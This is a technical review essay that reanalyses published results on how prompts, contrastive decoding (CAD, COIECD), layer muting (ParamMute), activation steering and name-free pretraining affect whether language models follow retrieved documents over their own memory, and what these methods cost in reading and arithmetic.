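If a method lowers the number of right answers by five, it must have turned at least five right answers into wrong ones. Hidden misreadings can't explain the drop, because those answers were already wrong. CAD and the Bob prompt raised the number of right answers on both altered sets, so the totals don't prove that either method made any right answers wrong. COIECD made right answers wrong on at least 2.0% of MuSiQue questions and 4.5% of SQuAD questions according to the error breakdown, but the minimum is zero according to the main results.

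The hidden-misreading explanation also has a weakness. It would require a hidden misreading in more than half of the questions where CAD removed another kind of error. With ordinary decoding, about 73% of the model's MuSiQue answers were either right or incorrect matches, and only 7% of these were incorrect matches. CAD reduced the other two kinds of error by 10.3 points in total. If the model had read the documents for those questions as accurately as the rest, incorrect matches would have risen by less than one point, but they rose by 5.6.

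Prompts and decoding rules may replace one kind of error with another, because a model may fall back on memory when it can't find the answer in the document. The questions it answers from memory would then be harder than average. *CoRect* (2026) offers a rough check using the "logit lens", which estimates which word the model would choose if it stopped at each successive layer. In 282 of 500 errors, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer. If a lead at a middle layer indicates a correct reading, then the model read the document correctly in a little over half of these errors and may not have in the rest. But the lead can also be a passing step in the calculation, so this is only weak evidence for a figure of about half.

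### Documents that nobody altered

Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on the original documents, where conflicts are much rarer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, in percent, was:

| | MuSiQue | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt and decoding | 84.0 | 95.2 |
| Attributed prompt | 80.4 | 94.2 |
| Bob prompt with instruction | 83.0 | 96.0 |
| Dependent role | 38.3 | 81.4 |
| CAD | 81.9 | 91.1 |
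| COIECD | 83.3 | 95.1 |

This test is cleaner because the faithful answer is also the true one, so a model no longer loses marks for doubting false claims. CAD lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MuSiQue (printed as 3.1 in the paper) and by 4.1 on SQuAD, so it must have turned at least 4% of the SQuAD answers from right to wrong. The Bob prompt and COIECD had almost no effect.

COIECD probably did little on these documents, because they contained few conflicts for it to detect. Its stability therefore shows that it can avoid intervening when there is little conflict, but not how well the model reads when COIECD does intervene, which is when incorrect matches rose.

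CAD's loss could also occur without any harm to comprehension. When the document agrees with the model's memory, the model can misread the document and still answer correctly. Suppose it had learned that Merz is chancellor and then misread the article as naming Klingbeil. Its memory might still lead it to answer "Merz". Without that memory, the same misreading would produce a wrong answer, so the user would lose a useful safeguard.

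### Accurate documents that contradict the model

A better test would use accurate documents that contradict what the model believes. The model could then rarely answer correctly from memory, so a correct answer would almost always show that it had used the document. Huang and colleagues built such a collection from six existing question sets. They asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without a document and kept only questions on which it gave the same answer at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus also both had to judge that this answer conflicted with the document. Human graders agreed with these judgments about 90% of the time.

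Huang and colleagues used the collection to test their own method, but they also ran prompts and COIECD for comparison. Context recall, the percentage of replies containing the document's answer, was:

| | Ordinary | Attributed prompt | Bob prompt | COIECD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 58.9 | 47.8 | 62.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.1 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.3 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
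| SearchQA | 66.8 | 62.5 | 52.3 | 69.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.9 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 73.1 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 63.6 |

The Bob prompt reduced context recall on every set. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, recall fell by 12.5 points, while answers from memory fell by only 3.2, from 13.9% to 10.7%. The model therefore stopped giving the document's answer on at least one question in eight. Two explanations that don't involve harm fit these losses poorly. The replies without the Bob prompt had contained the right answer, so the prompt was not just exposing earlier misreadings, and the answer in the model's memory was different, so memory had not been helping it answer correctly. If the scoring is sound, this is the strongest evidence so far that a prompt can make a model use a document less well.

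Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts and COIECD all reduce the number of correct answers. Their figures support this for the Bob prompt and mostly for the attributed prompt. COIECD's effect depended on the question set. It raised context recall on four of the six sets and lowered it on NewsQA and SQuAD, by 8.5 and 4.8 points. Average recall across all six barely changed, from 63.4% with ordinary decoding to 62.8% with COIECD.

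The same methods had almost the opposite effect on ConFiQA, a test with deliberately false documents. Some of its questions need one fact, some need several steps, and some come with documents that contain several false facts. Context recall was:

| | Ordinary | Attributed prompt | Bob prompt | COIECD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single fact | 26.2 | 47.3 | 66.2 | 71.7 |
| Several steps | 14.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 | 53.4 |
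| Several false facts | 4.5 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 57.1 |

The results differ partly because the ordinary model repeated its own answer 38.5% of the time on the single-fact questions but only 13.9% of the time on HotpotQA, so a method that discouraged this had more to gain on the single-fact questions. A lack of room for improvement explains why a prompt gains little on accurate documents, but it doesn't explain a loss of 12.5 points.

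COIECD more than tripled recall on the several-step questions, which is some evidence against the charge that the rule seriously damages reasoning over a document. The strength of that evidence depends on what the new correct answers replaced. Recall rose by 38.5 points while answers from memory fell by only about eight, from 25.0% to 17.1%, so most of the new correct answers replaced replies that had contained neither the document's answer nor the model's own. If those replies were misreadings, COIECD improved the model's reading, but if they were refusals to answer or objections that the document was false, it only made the model give an answer. Huang and colleagues do not report what those replies contained.

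### Correct readings that count as errors

All the results so far depend on string matching, which can mark a reply wrong even though the model understood the document. For example, the reply "Merz" fails if the expected answer is "Friedrich Merz". When Huang and colleagues examined 50 errors made by their own modified model, 48% were partial matches like this and another 20% were mistakes in the dataset. In 22%, the model had reverted to answering from memory. The rest involved ambiguous documents or invented answers. They did not do the same check for the Bob prompt, so nobody knows how much of its drop on HotpotQA came from wording.

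The Bob prompt appears to change how the model phrases its answers. In a harder version of the test, Huang and colleagues added two retrieved passages to each document and also recorded exact matches, where the reply is the accepted answer and nothing else. With the Bob prompt, at most 2.7% of replies on any of the six sets were exact matches, although 41% to 66% contained the answer. The model was evidently answering in longer phrases or sentences. Context recall counts a reply as correct if it has extra words around the answer, but not if it paraphrases the answer or shortens a name.

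CAD distorts replies in a different way. Jiang and colleagues built a test that sorts questions by what each model already knows. A question counts as known only if the model answers three versions of it correctly without a document, and as unknown only if it gets all three wrong. When Llama 3 8B was given correct documents, CAD cut its exact-match accuracy from 64.75% to 21.25% on known questions and from 59.5% to 21.75% on unknown ones, even though CAD is designed for unknown questions with correct documents.

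Many of the failed replies showed no sign of misreading. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B correctly named Sudan at a lower setting, but under CAD it went on to copy a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids. Qwen 2.5 7B stopped too early, answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark" and "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming". Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of web pages. Jiang and colleagues attribute all three faults to CAD exaggerating the differences between the two sets of predictions.

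Such replies could inflate the count of incorrect matches. "Greenland" is a wrong answer that appears in the document, so Zhang and colleagues' rule would classify it as a misreading unless the model had also said "Greenland" closed-book. A sentence copied word for word from the document would also count as one if correct replies must be identical to the accepted answer. The problem was probably milder in their tests because their prompts included worked examples, which usually teach a model to give short answers. They do not report checking any of the incorrect matches by hand.

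The faults in form also make it hard to see an effect on reasoning. If CAD damaged multi-step reasoning in particular, it should do more harm on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, where most questions ask for a single fact. Jiang and colleagues found that with CAD, Llama 3 8B's exact-match accuracy fell by 71% on HotpotQA (from 18.6% to 5.4%) and by 66% on TriviaQA (from 54.4% to 18.6%). With Qwen 2.5 7B, both scores fell by over 80%. A general fault in how the model finishes its replies would explain these results better than a specific failure of reasoning.

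Refusals can make a model look more faithful while making it less useful, because a model that declines to answer makes no overconfidence errors and no incorrect matches. Under the dependent role, Llama 3.1 8B made overconfidence errors on only 3.1% of the altered MuSiQue questions, but nearly half of all its replies fell into the third group of errors. Its accuracy on the unaltered documents fell from 84.0% to 38.3%. The prompt clearly failed here, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to read.

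### Do the results hold for other models?

Replacing the string comparison with a more flexible judge makes some of these problems smaller. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, had GPT-4o grade the answers. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write one passage that supported the true fact and another that supported an altered one. Accuracy on the two kinds of passage, in percent, was:

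| | True: ordinary | True: CAD | True: COIECD | Altered: ordinary | Altered: CAD | Altered: COIECD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.1 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 53.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.5 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 65.7 | 77.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 22.9 | 70.3 | 56.4 | 49.7 | 67.9 |

Zhou, Li and colleagues stress that CAD lowered accuracy on true passages by 13.6 points on average. Nearly all of that drop comes from Mistral 7B, whose accuracy fell by 53 points. The two Llama 2 models improved, perhaps because some of the true passages corrected things they had wrong. Mistral's drop may reflect garbled output, which Jiang and colleagues saw from the same model family at the same CAD strength. GPT-4o, which graded the answers, could accept a paraphrase but was told to reject any reply with incorrect or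 unsupported content, so stray text would still count against the model.

CAD lowered accuracy most consistently on ordinary TriviaQA questions, where all four models lost at least 22 points. Llama 3 8B fell from 88.6% to 55.8%. Models tend to have the answers to TriviaQA questions in memory. In Huang and colleagues' screening, Llama 3 8B's own answer already matched the document on about three quarters of TriviaQA questions, compared with roughly a quarter of SQuAD questions. CAD's formula penalizes answers that a model already has in memory, so this loss would be expected even in a model with perfect reading comprehension. COIECD largely avoided the loss on the Llama models, but on Mistral 7B it lowered TriviaQA accuracy by almost 17 points and SQuAD accuracy by 19.

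Zhang and colleagues' results with other models vary just as widely. On the altered MuSiQue documents, CAD raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 66.1% to 76.3% but lowered DeepSeek MoE 16B's from 67.4% to 52.8%. The Bob prompt had steadier effects, improving Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on both altered sets by half a point to four points.

The Bob prompt has had opposite effects on the same model in different studies. FaithEval pairs school science questions with documents that support a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompt raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on it from 53.1% to 56.7%, while Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the same model's score from 55.9% to 49.4%. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues included worked examples, while the prompt that Huang and colleagues print contains only the document, the question and the wording about Bob. Zhou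 and colleagues' original experiments had shown that worked examples could matter more than the wording. The losses on HotpotQA may therefore be due more to the lack of worked examples than to suppression by prompting in general.

All these comparisons, including those in the two papers from 2026, use open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 16 billion parameters. Newer models read much better, so there may be fewer cases where they misread a passage but answer correctly from memory. The counts from older models can't show how many fewer. CAD and COIECD also need the model's scores for every candidate word. Jiang and colleagues point out that commercial services such as GPT-4 and Claude return only text, not these scores, so prompts are the practical option for their users. The totals above don't allow a check of individual answers, but users can test a prompt by asking the same questions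 with and without it and having someone read every answer that changed from right to wrong.

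## What is lost when the layers that hold knowledge are switched off?

Huang and colleagues developed ParamMute, which weakens the parts of the network that seem to hold parametric knowledge. It therefore tests whether suppression harms reasoning more directly than prompts and decoding rules do. They measured arithmetic and reading as well as faithfulness.

### Feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values

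Llama 3 8B, the model used in the main experiments, processes text through 32 blocks in sequence. Each block has two parts. The *attention* part moves information between positions in the text, for example from "Merz" in the document to the position where the answer will go. The *feed-forward layer* then processes each position separately. At each position, a list of numbers, $h$, represents what the model has computed there so far, and both parts of the block add their outputs to these numbers.

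Researchers often describe a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. Each of its neurons has a key $k_i$, which is a pattern to match against $h$, and a value $v_i$, which the neuron adds to $h$ when the pattern is present:

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot h)$$

The number $a_i$ is the neuron's *activation*, and it is large when $h$ matches the key well. (Llama computes each activation from two matches instead of one, but the principle is the same.) Suppose one key matches questions about the German chancellor, and its value makes "Scholz" more likely. The neuron would then push the model toward "Scholz" whatever the document contained.

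A neuron's value can be something other than a fact. For example, a neuron whose key matches the words "half as many" might add something that causes later layers to divide by two. The same formula applies to this neuron and to one that stores a fact, so a layer that stores many facts may also carry out steps of a calculation.

### How ParamMute selects and mutes layers

Huang and colleagues compared answers that followed an accurate document with answers that contradicted it. They measured how active each feed-forward layer was while the model produced each group of answers, and subtracted one figure from the other. The layers that were disproportionately active when the model contradicted the document were in the middle and later blocks.

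ParamMute takes the eight layers with the largest gap and multiplies their activations by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h + \lambda \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, while setting $\lambda = 0$ switches the layer off, so $h$ passes to the next block unchanged. Light retraining then teaches the model to rely more on the retrieved text.

Eight feed-forward layers contain about 1.4 billion of Llama 3 8B's 8 billion weights, so fully suppressing them disables roughly a sixth of the model. They stay suppressed for every question, including those for which the model's memory is up to date.

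ParamMute selects layers based only on how much their activity differs between unfaithful and faithful answers. Suppose one layer has an activity of 40 during unfaithful answers and 30 during faithful ones, while another has 20 and 15. ParamMute would mute the first layer first because its gap is larger, even though that layer is also the more active of the two when the model answers faithfully. The gap might not reflect recall at all. If the model contradicts documents mostly when they are hard to follow, some layers could be more active during unfaithful answers because the text is harder.

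Muting a layer can help with one task and hurt another. Suppose that without the layer, the model gives "Merz" a score of 5 and "Scholz" 2, and that the layer adds 0.5 to "Merz" and 4 to "Scholz", which puts "Scholz" ahead. In an arithmetic problem whose answer is 26, the same layer might add 3 to the score for 26 and nothing to the score for a wrong answer.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
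| Merz (correct) | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| Scholz (outdated) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 26 (correct) | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 24 (wrong) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Halving the layer's activations corrects the answer about the chancellor and keeps the arithmetic right, though by a smaller margin. Switching the layer off makes the arithmetic wrong without further improving the answer about the chancellor. Whether a real model has a good middle setting depends on how much recalling facts and reasoning overlap.

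### A modest gain, mostly from retraining

Huang and colleagues' CoFaithfulQA consists of six sets of accurate documents that contradict Llama 3 8B's own answers. On these sets, ParamMute raised the average share of replies containing the document's answer (context recall) from 63.4% to 69.5%, and lowered the share containing the model's remembered answer (memory recall) from 10.9% to 6.2%. If few replies contained both answers, the share containing neither fell slightly, from 25.7% to 24.3%, so ParamMute didn't just replace remembered answers with other wrong ones, as the Bob prompt had done on the same questions.

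However, the figures combine the effects of muting and retraining. Huang and colleagues separated them in an *ablation*, a test that removes one component of a method at a time, and found that muting accounted for only a little of the gain. A developer who retrained the model and left all its layers working would keep most of the benefit.

The number of muted layers also matters, since context recall drops sharply once ParamMute mutes ten or more. The additional layers evidently do some work that the model needs for reading or for writing out its answer, because muting layers that held only facts would make remembered answers rarer without making the model worse at answering from a document. The ninth and tenth layers to be muted have smaller activity gaps than the first eight, so they may be less specialized in recall. Still, if muting two more layers can undo the method's benefit, it has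 little margin for error.

### What happened to arithmetic and reading

The costs are in an appendix, where Huang and colleagues tested the modified model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words. With ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training without muting any layers, the model solved 64.1%. ParamMute's results depended on how far it turned the layers down:

| Setting | GSM8K problems solved (%) |
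| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 |
| λ = 1 (no suppression) | 63.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 54.4 |
| λ = 0 (full suppression) | 9.9 |

With its layers fully active, the retrained model scored almost as high as the ordinarily trained one, so the loss came from muting the layers rather than from the retraining. Halving the layers' activations lowered the score by about nine points, and switching them off lowered it by about another 44.

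GSM8K problems take several steps, and one mistake usually spoils the answer, so small faults can lower the score a lot. Suppose every problem had four steps and the model had the same chance $p$ of getting each one right. It would solve a share $p^4$ of the problems. A score of 63.7% would then correspond to about 89% of steps being right, 54.4% to 86%, and 9.9% to 56%. On this rough model, half suppression lowers accuracy on each step only slightly, while full suppression makes the model fail at nearly half of the steps.

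Reading comprehension also declined. The score on CoQA, a set of questions asked as a conversation, fell from 57.5 with no suppression to 45.6 with full suppression. That is a loss of about a fifth, compared with more than four fifths on GSM8K.

Scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, stayed near chance. This is not evidence in ParamMute's favor, because the model was already close to guessing and had almost no accuracy to lose.

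### Did the model lose knowledge or the ability to use it?

Huang and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that ParamMute suppresses parametric knowledge. This is hard to accept for GSM8K if "knowledge" has its ordinary meaning. In a typical problem, a baker might make 12 trays of 8 rolls and sell 70, and the model must find how many are left. Every fact about the baker is in the problem, but the model has to work out that it should multiply and then subtract, and do both correctly.

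Their interpretation is more plausible if knowledge includes arithmetic facts. A person working out that 12 trays of 8 make 96 rolls usually remembers the product instead of counting, and a model may do something similar. In Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues' experiment, switching off layers hurt arithmetic as well as factual recall, so those layers could have stored multiplication facts.

Even so, the multiplication table never conflicts with a news article. A method meant to stop a model from answering "Scholz" has removed something the model needs to reason about the text it is given. The user gets the wrong number of rolls whether the model has lost knowledge or a skill, though the distinction matters for theories of how models work.

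CoQA is a stronger test of the interpretation because it was built to measure reading comprehension. According to Stanford NLP's *CoQA* page, pairs of people discussed a passage, one asking questions and the other answering, and each answer comes with the part of the passage that supports it. Almost half of the questions refer back to earlier parts of the conversation. In one conversation about the Vatican Library, the questioner asks what the library is for, then "for what subjects?", and then "and?", which nobody could answer from general knowledge. The expected answer is "philosophy, science and theology".

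The CoQA score only measures reading if the model can see the passage. Huang and colleagues ran their tests with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program. The Japanese blogger iwiwi (2023) explains in *lm-eval-harnessでよく使われている評価タスク (LAMBADA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, CoQA)* that, for CoQA, the program gives the model the story and some earlier questions with their answers, and the model then answers the last question. If Huang and colleagues kept this standard setup, the model could see the passages, and the fall of nearly 12 points was on questions that the supplied text answers.

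Part of that fall may not reflect damage to comprehension. Some CoQA passages describe well-known things, so a model might answer from memory that the Vatican Library dates from 1475 without reading carefully. Muting could then expose misreadings that memory had hidden. The scoring could also lower the results because, as iwiwi notes, the program checks for exact matches and measures how many words the reply shares with the accepted answer. A muted model that gave correct answers in longer sentences would therefore lose points. Neither explanation applies much to GSM8K, where the model can't know the answer in advance and the reply is a number.

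Suppression slightly raised context recall on CoFaithfulQA but lowered scores on CoQA, though both measure answers drawn from a document. Retraining may explain the difference. It gives the model practice at answering single questions from a retrieved document, which could compensate for the suppressed layers on such questions but not on conversational ones like "and?". If so, the faithfulness tests are too similar to the retraining to reveal the damage.

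### Would muting any eight layers do the same?

A simpler explanation for all these losses is that a model works badly when a sixth of it is missing. During training, each block learned to work on the output of the blocks before it. When eight feed-forward layers add nothing, the later blocks receive input unlike any they were trained on. Arithmetic would suffer first because an error at any step spoils the answer, while the model might still be able to answer a question about one sentence. This explanation doesn't require the muted layers to hold knowledge, and it also fits the sharp drop in context recall at ten layers.

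Huang and colleagues include randomly chosen layers among their controls. If switching off random layers improves faithfulness less than switching off the selected ones, the selected layers matter for faithfulness. Explaining the arithmetic loss requires the same comparison on GSM8K. If switching off eight random feed-forward layers at similar depths also brought the score down to about 10%, the loss would come from missing layers in general. If the score stayed near 60%, the selected layers would have a special role in arithmetic, though it would still be unclear whether they store number facts or carry out the steps.

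Removing parts of a model doesn't always cause general damage. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ et al., 2025) looked for individual weights that matter for mathematics. It ranked weights by size and by the activity passing through them, then excluded those that also mattered for general language tasks. Removing these math-specific weights destroyed the model's mathematical ability without significantly affecting its general language ability. Scaling them by a small constant instead improved GSM8K results by 4 to 17%.

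A model can therefore lose the ability to do arithmetic and still write fluent, sensible prose. A developer who muted some layers and read a few of the model's answers might not notice anything wrong. The experiment also suggests that ParamMute's results reflect more than a loss of mathematics, because the CoQA score fell as well.

ParamMute selects layers only by whether they are more active in unfaithful answers, without the filter that Christ and colleagues used. It could also measure which of those layers matter for arithmetic and reading, and spare them. That might be impossible with whole layers, because each contains thousands of neurons with different functions.

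### Changing one direction instead of eight layers

Other researchers have tried to change less of the network. Some adjust individual attention heads, the units in the attention part that each move a particular kind of information. Others adjust either single neurons or *features*, which are patterns of activity that a second network has learned to pick out. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, adding one fixed list of numbers, called a *steering direction*, to $h$ in a single layer.

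To find the direction, they run a model on the same questions with and without a false passage. One prompt asks only "What is the capital of France?" and the other first states that the capital is Lyon. They keep questions that the model answers correctly by itself in five wordings but answers falsely with the passage. Then they average $h$ at the end of each kind of prompt and pick the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions. The steering direction $v$ is the difference between them:

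$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{without passage}} - \bar{h}_{\text{with passage}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward its memory, and a negative one pushes it toward the passage. Steering applies only at the last position of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole document with every layer working normally, so steering should interfere with reading much less than ParamMute does.

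A model can understand a passage without accepting it, as one example shows. Llama 3.1 8B was asked how many episodes the fourth season of *The Flash* has and given a passage that falsely gives the number as 360. Without steering, it answered 23. With moderate steering toward the passage, it replied that the correct answer should be 23, not 360. With stronger steering, it answered 360. The second reply shows that the model had found the passage's answer and rejected it, so in this case the steering affected which answer it gave, not whether it understood the passage.

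Lou and colleagues compared their direction with several earlier methods. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on MacNoise, a set of questions with false passages. The third column gives the share of replies that contained only the passage's answer, and the last column shows whether Lou and colleagues also tried the method on a wider range of tasks.

| Method | What it changes | Passage's answer (%) | Wider tests |
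| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 25.4 | |
| PH3 | attention heads | 32.4 | no |
| IRCAN | single neurons | 36.1 | no |
| JUICE | attention heads | 38.5 | yes |
| Steering direction | one direction in one layer | 40.6 | yes |
| SpARE | learned features | 42.4 | no |

All five methods made the models follow the passages more often, but the size of the increase varied by model. On questions with substituted answers, the steering direction raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, where two other methods did slightly better.

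Lou and colleagues also ran a control similar in purpose to muting random layers. They computed directions from passages that agreed with the model and from irrelevant ones, which involve no conflict. On MacNoise, these directions raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 27.4% to 31.2% and 34.0% respectively, while the direction from conflicting passages raised it to 44.5%. Some of the effect therefore comes from a general push toward whatever text is in the prompt, but most of it depends on the conflict.

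### The side effects of steering

Steering has costs even when nothing contradicts the model. Lou and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and applied the same steering without a conflicting passage. These are the percentages it still got right:

| | Steered toward memory | Steered toward the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
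| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |

Steering toward the passage lowered scores by 8 to 15 points. Steering toward memory lowered them even more on three of the four sets, although it should have made the remembered answer easier to give. Much of the loss probably comes from disturbing the network in either direction, rather than from suppressing knowledge. The comparison isn't quite fair because the steering toward memory was stronger. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that every loss after an intervention means knowledge has gone. Huang and colleagues interpret ParamMute's loss that way.

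Stronger steering also left fewer usable replies. Lou and colleagues report how many valid replies lie behind each of their percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of replies with the passage's answer:

| | Valid replies, before → after | Share with passage's answer (%) | Number with passage's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaConflict | 1,711 → 1,292 | 81.8 → 98.8 | 1,400 → 1,276 |
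| MacNoise | 1,047 → 706 | 27.3 → 43.8 | 286 → 309 |
| MemoTrap | 624 → 571 | 30.1 → 58.0 | 188 → 331 |
| CounterFact | 2,160 → 2,005 | 60.8 → 63.0 | 1,313 → 1,263 |

The percentages must leave out the invalid replies, since 98.8% of 1,711 is more than 1,292. If the missing replies were unusable, steering made the model give the passage's answer less often on ParaConflict and CounterFact, and only slightly more often on MacNoise. The only large gain was on MemoTrap, which asks for an unexpected ending to a familiar phrase. The memorization ratio can mislead in the same way. Slightly stronger steering on MacNoise, with $\alpha$ at −1.6 instead of −1.4, cut the number of valid replies from 706 to 147.

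Results were more encouraging in wider tests, where Lou and colleagues applied the direction to four models on seven sets of tasks involving retrieved documents, long conversations and detailed instructions. The direction raised the average score in all 28 combinations of model and task set. JUICE, the attention-head method, lowered it in 23 of them. Changing a smaller part of the network than ParamMute does evidently doesn't always prevent side effects.

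Steering produced its largest gains on RGB, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 62% to 82%. RGB supplies false documents and counts the false answer as correct, so the higher score means the model was more faithful to the documents but less factually accurate. LongMemEval comes closer to testing reasoning, because its questions can require a model to combine events from several conversations or put them in order. Scores there rose by only one to two points, from 43.2% to 45.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is some evidence that steering doesn't damage reasoning over a text. However, the appendix describes the steering strength as fixed in advance but also mentions evaluating every strength on each task. If the reported scores are the best of several, a gain this small could be luck.

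There is also some doubt about whether steering pushed the model toward the text or toward its memory. The appendix lists errors on these tasks that steering corrected, and all of the corrections used a positive $\alpha$, which the paper defines as steering toward memory. Unless Lou and colleagues reversed the sign for these tasks, the listed corrections aren't evidence that relying more on the text helped.

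They ran no arithmetic test, so we can't compare their direction with ParamMute on the task where ParamMute did the most harm. GSM8K would be a good test because its problems contain no false passages, so a drop in the score could not be mistaken for greater faithfulness.

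## Can a model be trained to rely on the text without reading it less well?

ParamMute disables parts of a network that serve several functions. A developer could avoid that problem by training a model that never learns the facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, and their models answered questions about supplied text better than ordinary ones. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a model needs its own factual knowledge to read well.

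### Training on text without names

Cohen and colleagues used a name-recognition program to replace names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document, but the same placeholder can stand for someone else in another document. The sentence about the German government might become "PERSON12 has succeeded PERSON47 as chancellor, with PERSON83 as his deputy." A model can learn what "succeeded" and "deputy" mean from such sentences, but not that Merz is chancellor. Dates and numbers stay in the text, and the program missed about 13% of the names.

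They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. The longest run used 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and SmolLM, a small open design with 1.7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned both models on example questions from each test. For the nameless model, their software also put placeholders into the test questions and passages, and restored the real names in the answers. The scores, in percent, were:

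| | Ordinary | Nameless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA, no passage | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, no passage | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with passage | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench, with source text | 70.4 | 80.3 |

In LAMA, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement. In FEVER, it judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in HaluBench, whether an answer contains something its source doesn't support. The nameless model could answer almost nothing without a passage, but with one it beat the ordinary model on every test, as did the nameless model in each of the other six pairs.

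The nameless models also coped better with poor evidence. With complete evidence, the two kinds of model scored almost the same, 92.0% and 91.2%. When Cohen and colleagues truncated the evidence, the nameless model scored 86.1% and the ordinary one 82.3%. The gap was similar when they added misleading sentences. This is only weak evidence that memory doesn't protect a model from misreading, because a model this small remembers little.

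### How much do the placeholders explain?

Damaging the training text in other ways helped much less than hiding names. On Natural Questions, with passages from a search system, the ordinary model scored 35.7% and the model trained with names hidden scored 44.9%. Hiding random words instead raised the score to 36.9%, hiding whole stretches of text to 37.5%, and swapping each name for a random one of the same type to 38.1%.

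The result for swapped names is evidence against the idea that missing facts explain the gain. A model trained on text in which random people become chancellor can't learn who really holds the office, yet swapping names produced only about a quarter of the improvement that placeholders did. The placeholders probably helped in some other way.

The placeholders may simply make the test easier. PERSON12 is a single token labelled as a person. A model asked "who" can therefore copy one of three obvious candidates from the sentence about Merz without spelling a name. The ordinary model had no such labels, so the comparison would have been fairer if it had also been fine-tuned and tested with placeholders. Cohen and colleagues report no such test.

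They tested a nameless model on text with real names, and its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, still higher than any ordinary model's score in the main results. However, this test left out SQuAD and Natural Questions, where the answer is often a name that the model can copy. Some of the other scores conflict with the main results. With placeholders, the model got 69.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but no model in the main results got more than 48.3%.

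SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, depends less on copying names. A nameless model with one billion parameters averaged 65.8% on it, compared with 64.4% for its ordinary counterpart. Removing names made almost no difference on the two tests that measure reading directly. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the nameless model scored 70.5% and the ordinary one 70.6%. On MultiRC, which asks questions that depend on several sentences, they scored 64.5% and 64.4%.

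Cohen and colleagues also varied how many of the recognized names they replaced, and tried giving an ordinary model further training on nameless text:

| Training text | Reading (%) | Recall without a passage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary, then all replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

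(The reading averages for the ordinary and fully nameless models are both about 7.5 points lower than the main results imply, so the differences are more reliable than the levels.)

Replacing half of the names removed more than a third of the model's recall but improved reading by only 1.4 points. Further training on nameless text gave an ordinary model about three quarters of the full reading gain, even though the model kept most of its recall. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. Still, nameless text seems to help mainly by giving a model practice in working out from the document who did what, and less by making it forget facts.

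Accuracy on PIQA rose from 75.0% to 80.7%. Placeholders don't explain this gain well, because PIQA's questions are about everyday objects and rarely contain names. A model that is trained less on names may learn more about everything else.

Accuracy also rose from 66.7% to 71.6% on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. One published example casts doubt on what this measures. The question asks whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, and the software replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195. The nameless model correctly answered "no", but it could hardly have worked that out from a question that no longer named the device.

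The models were also weak at reading comprehension. The ordinary model got half of the SQuAD questions right even after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B got 95.2% in Zhang and colleagues' test with unaltered documents, though the scoring may differ. A method that helps a model that scores 50% may not help one that scores 95%. Fine-tuning could also have hidden some damage, because it trained the models on the same tasks that Cohen and colleagues tested.

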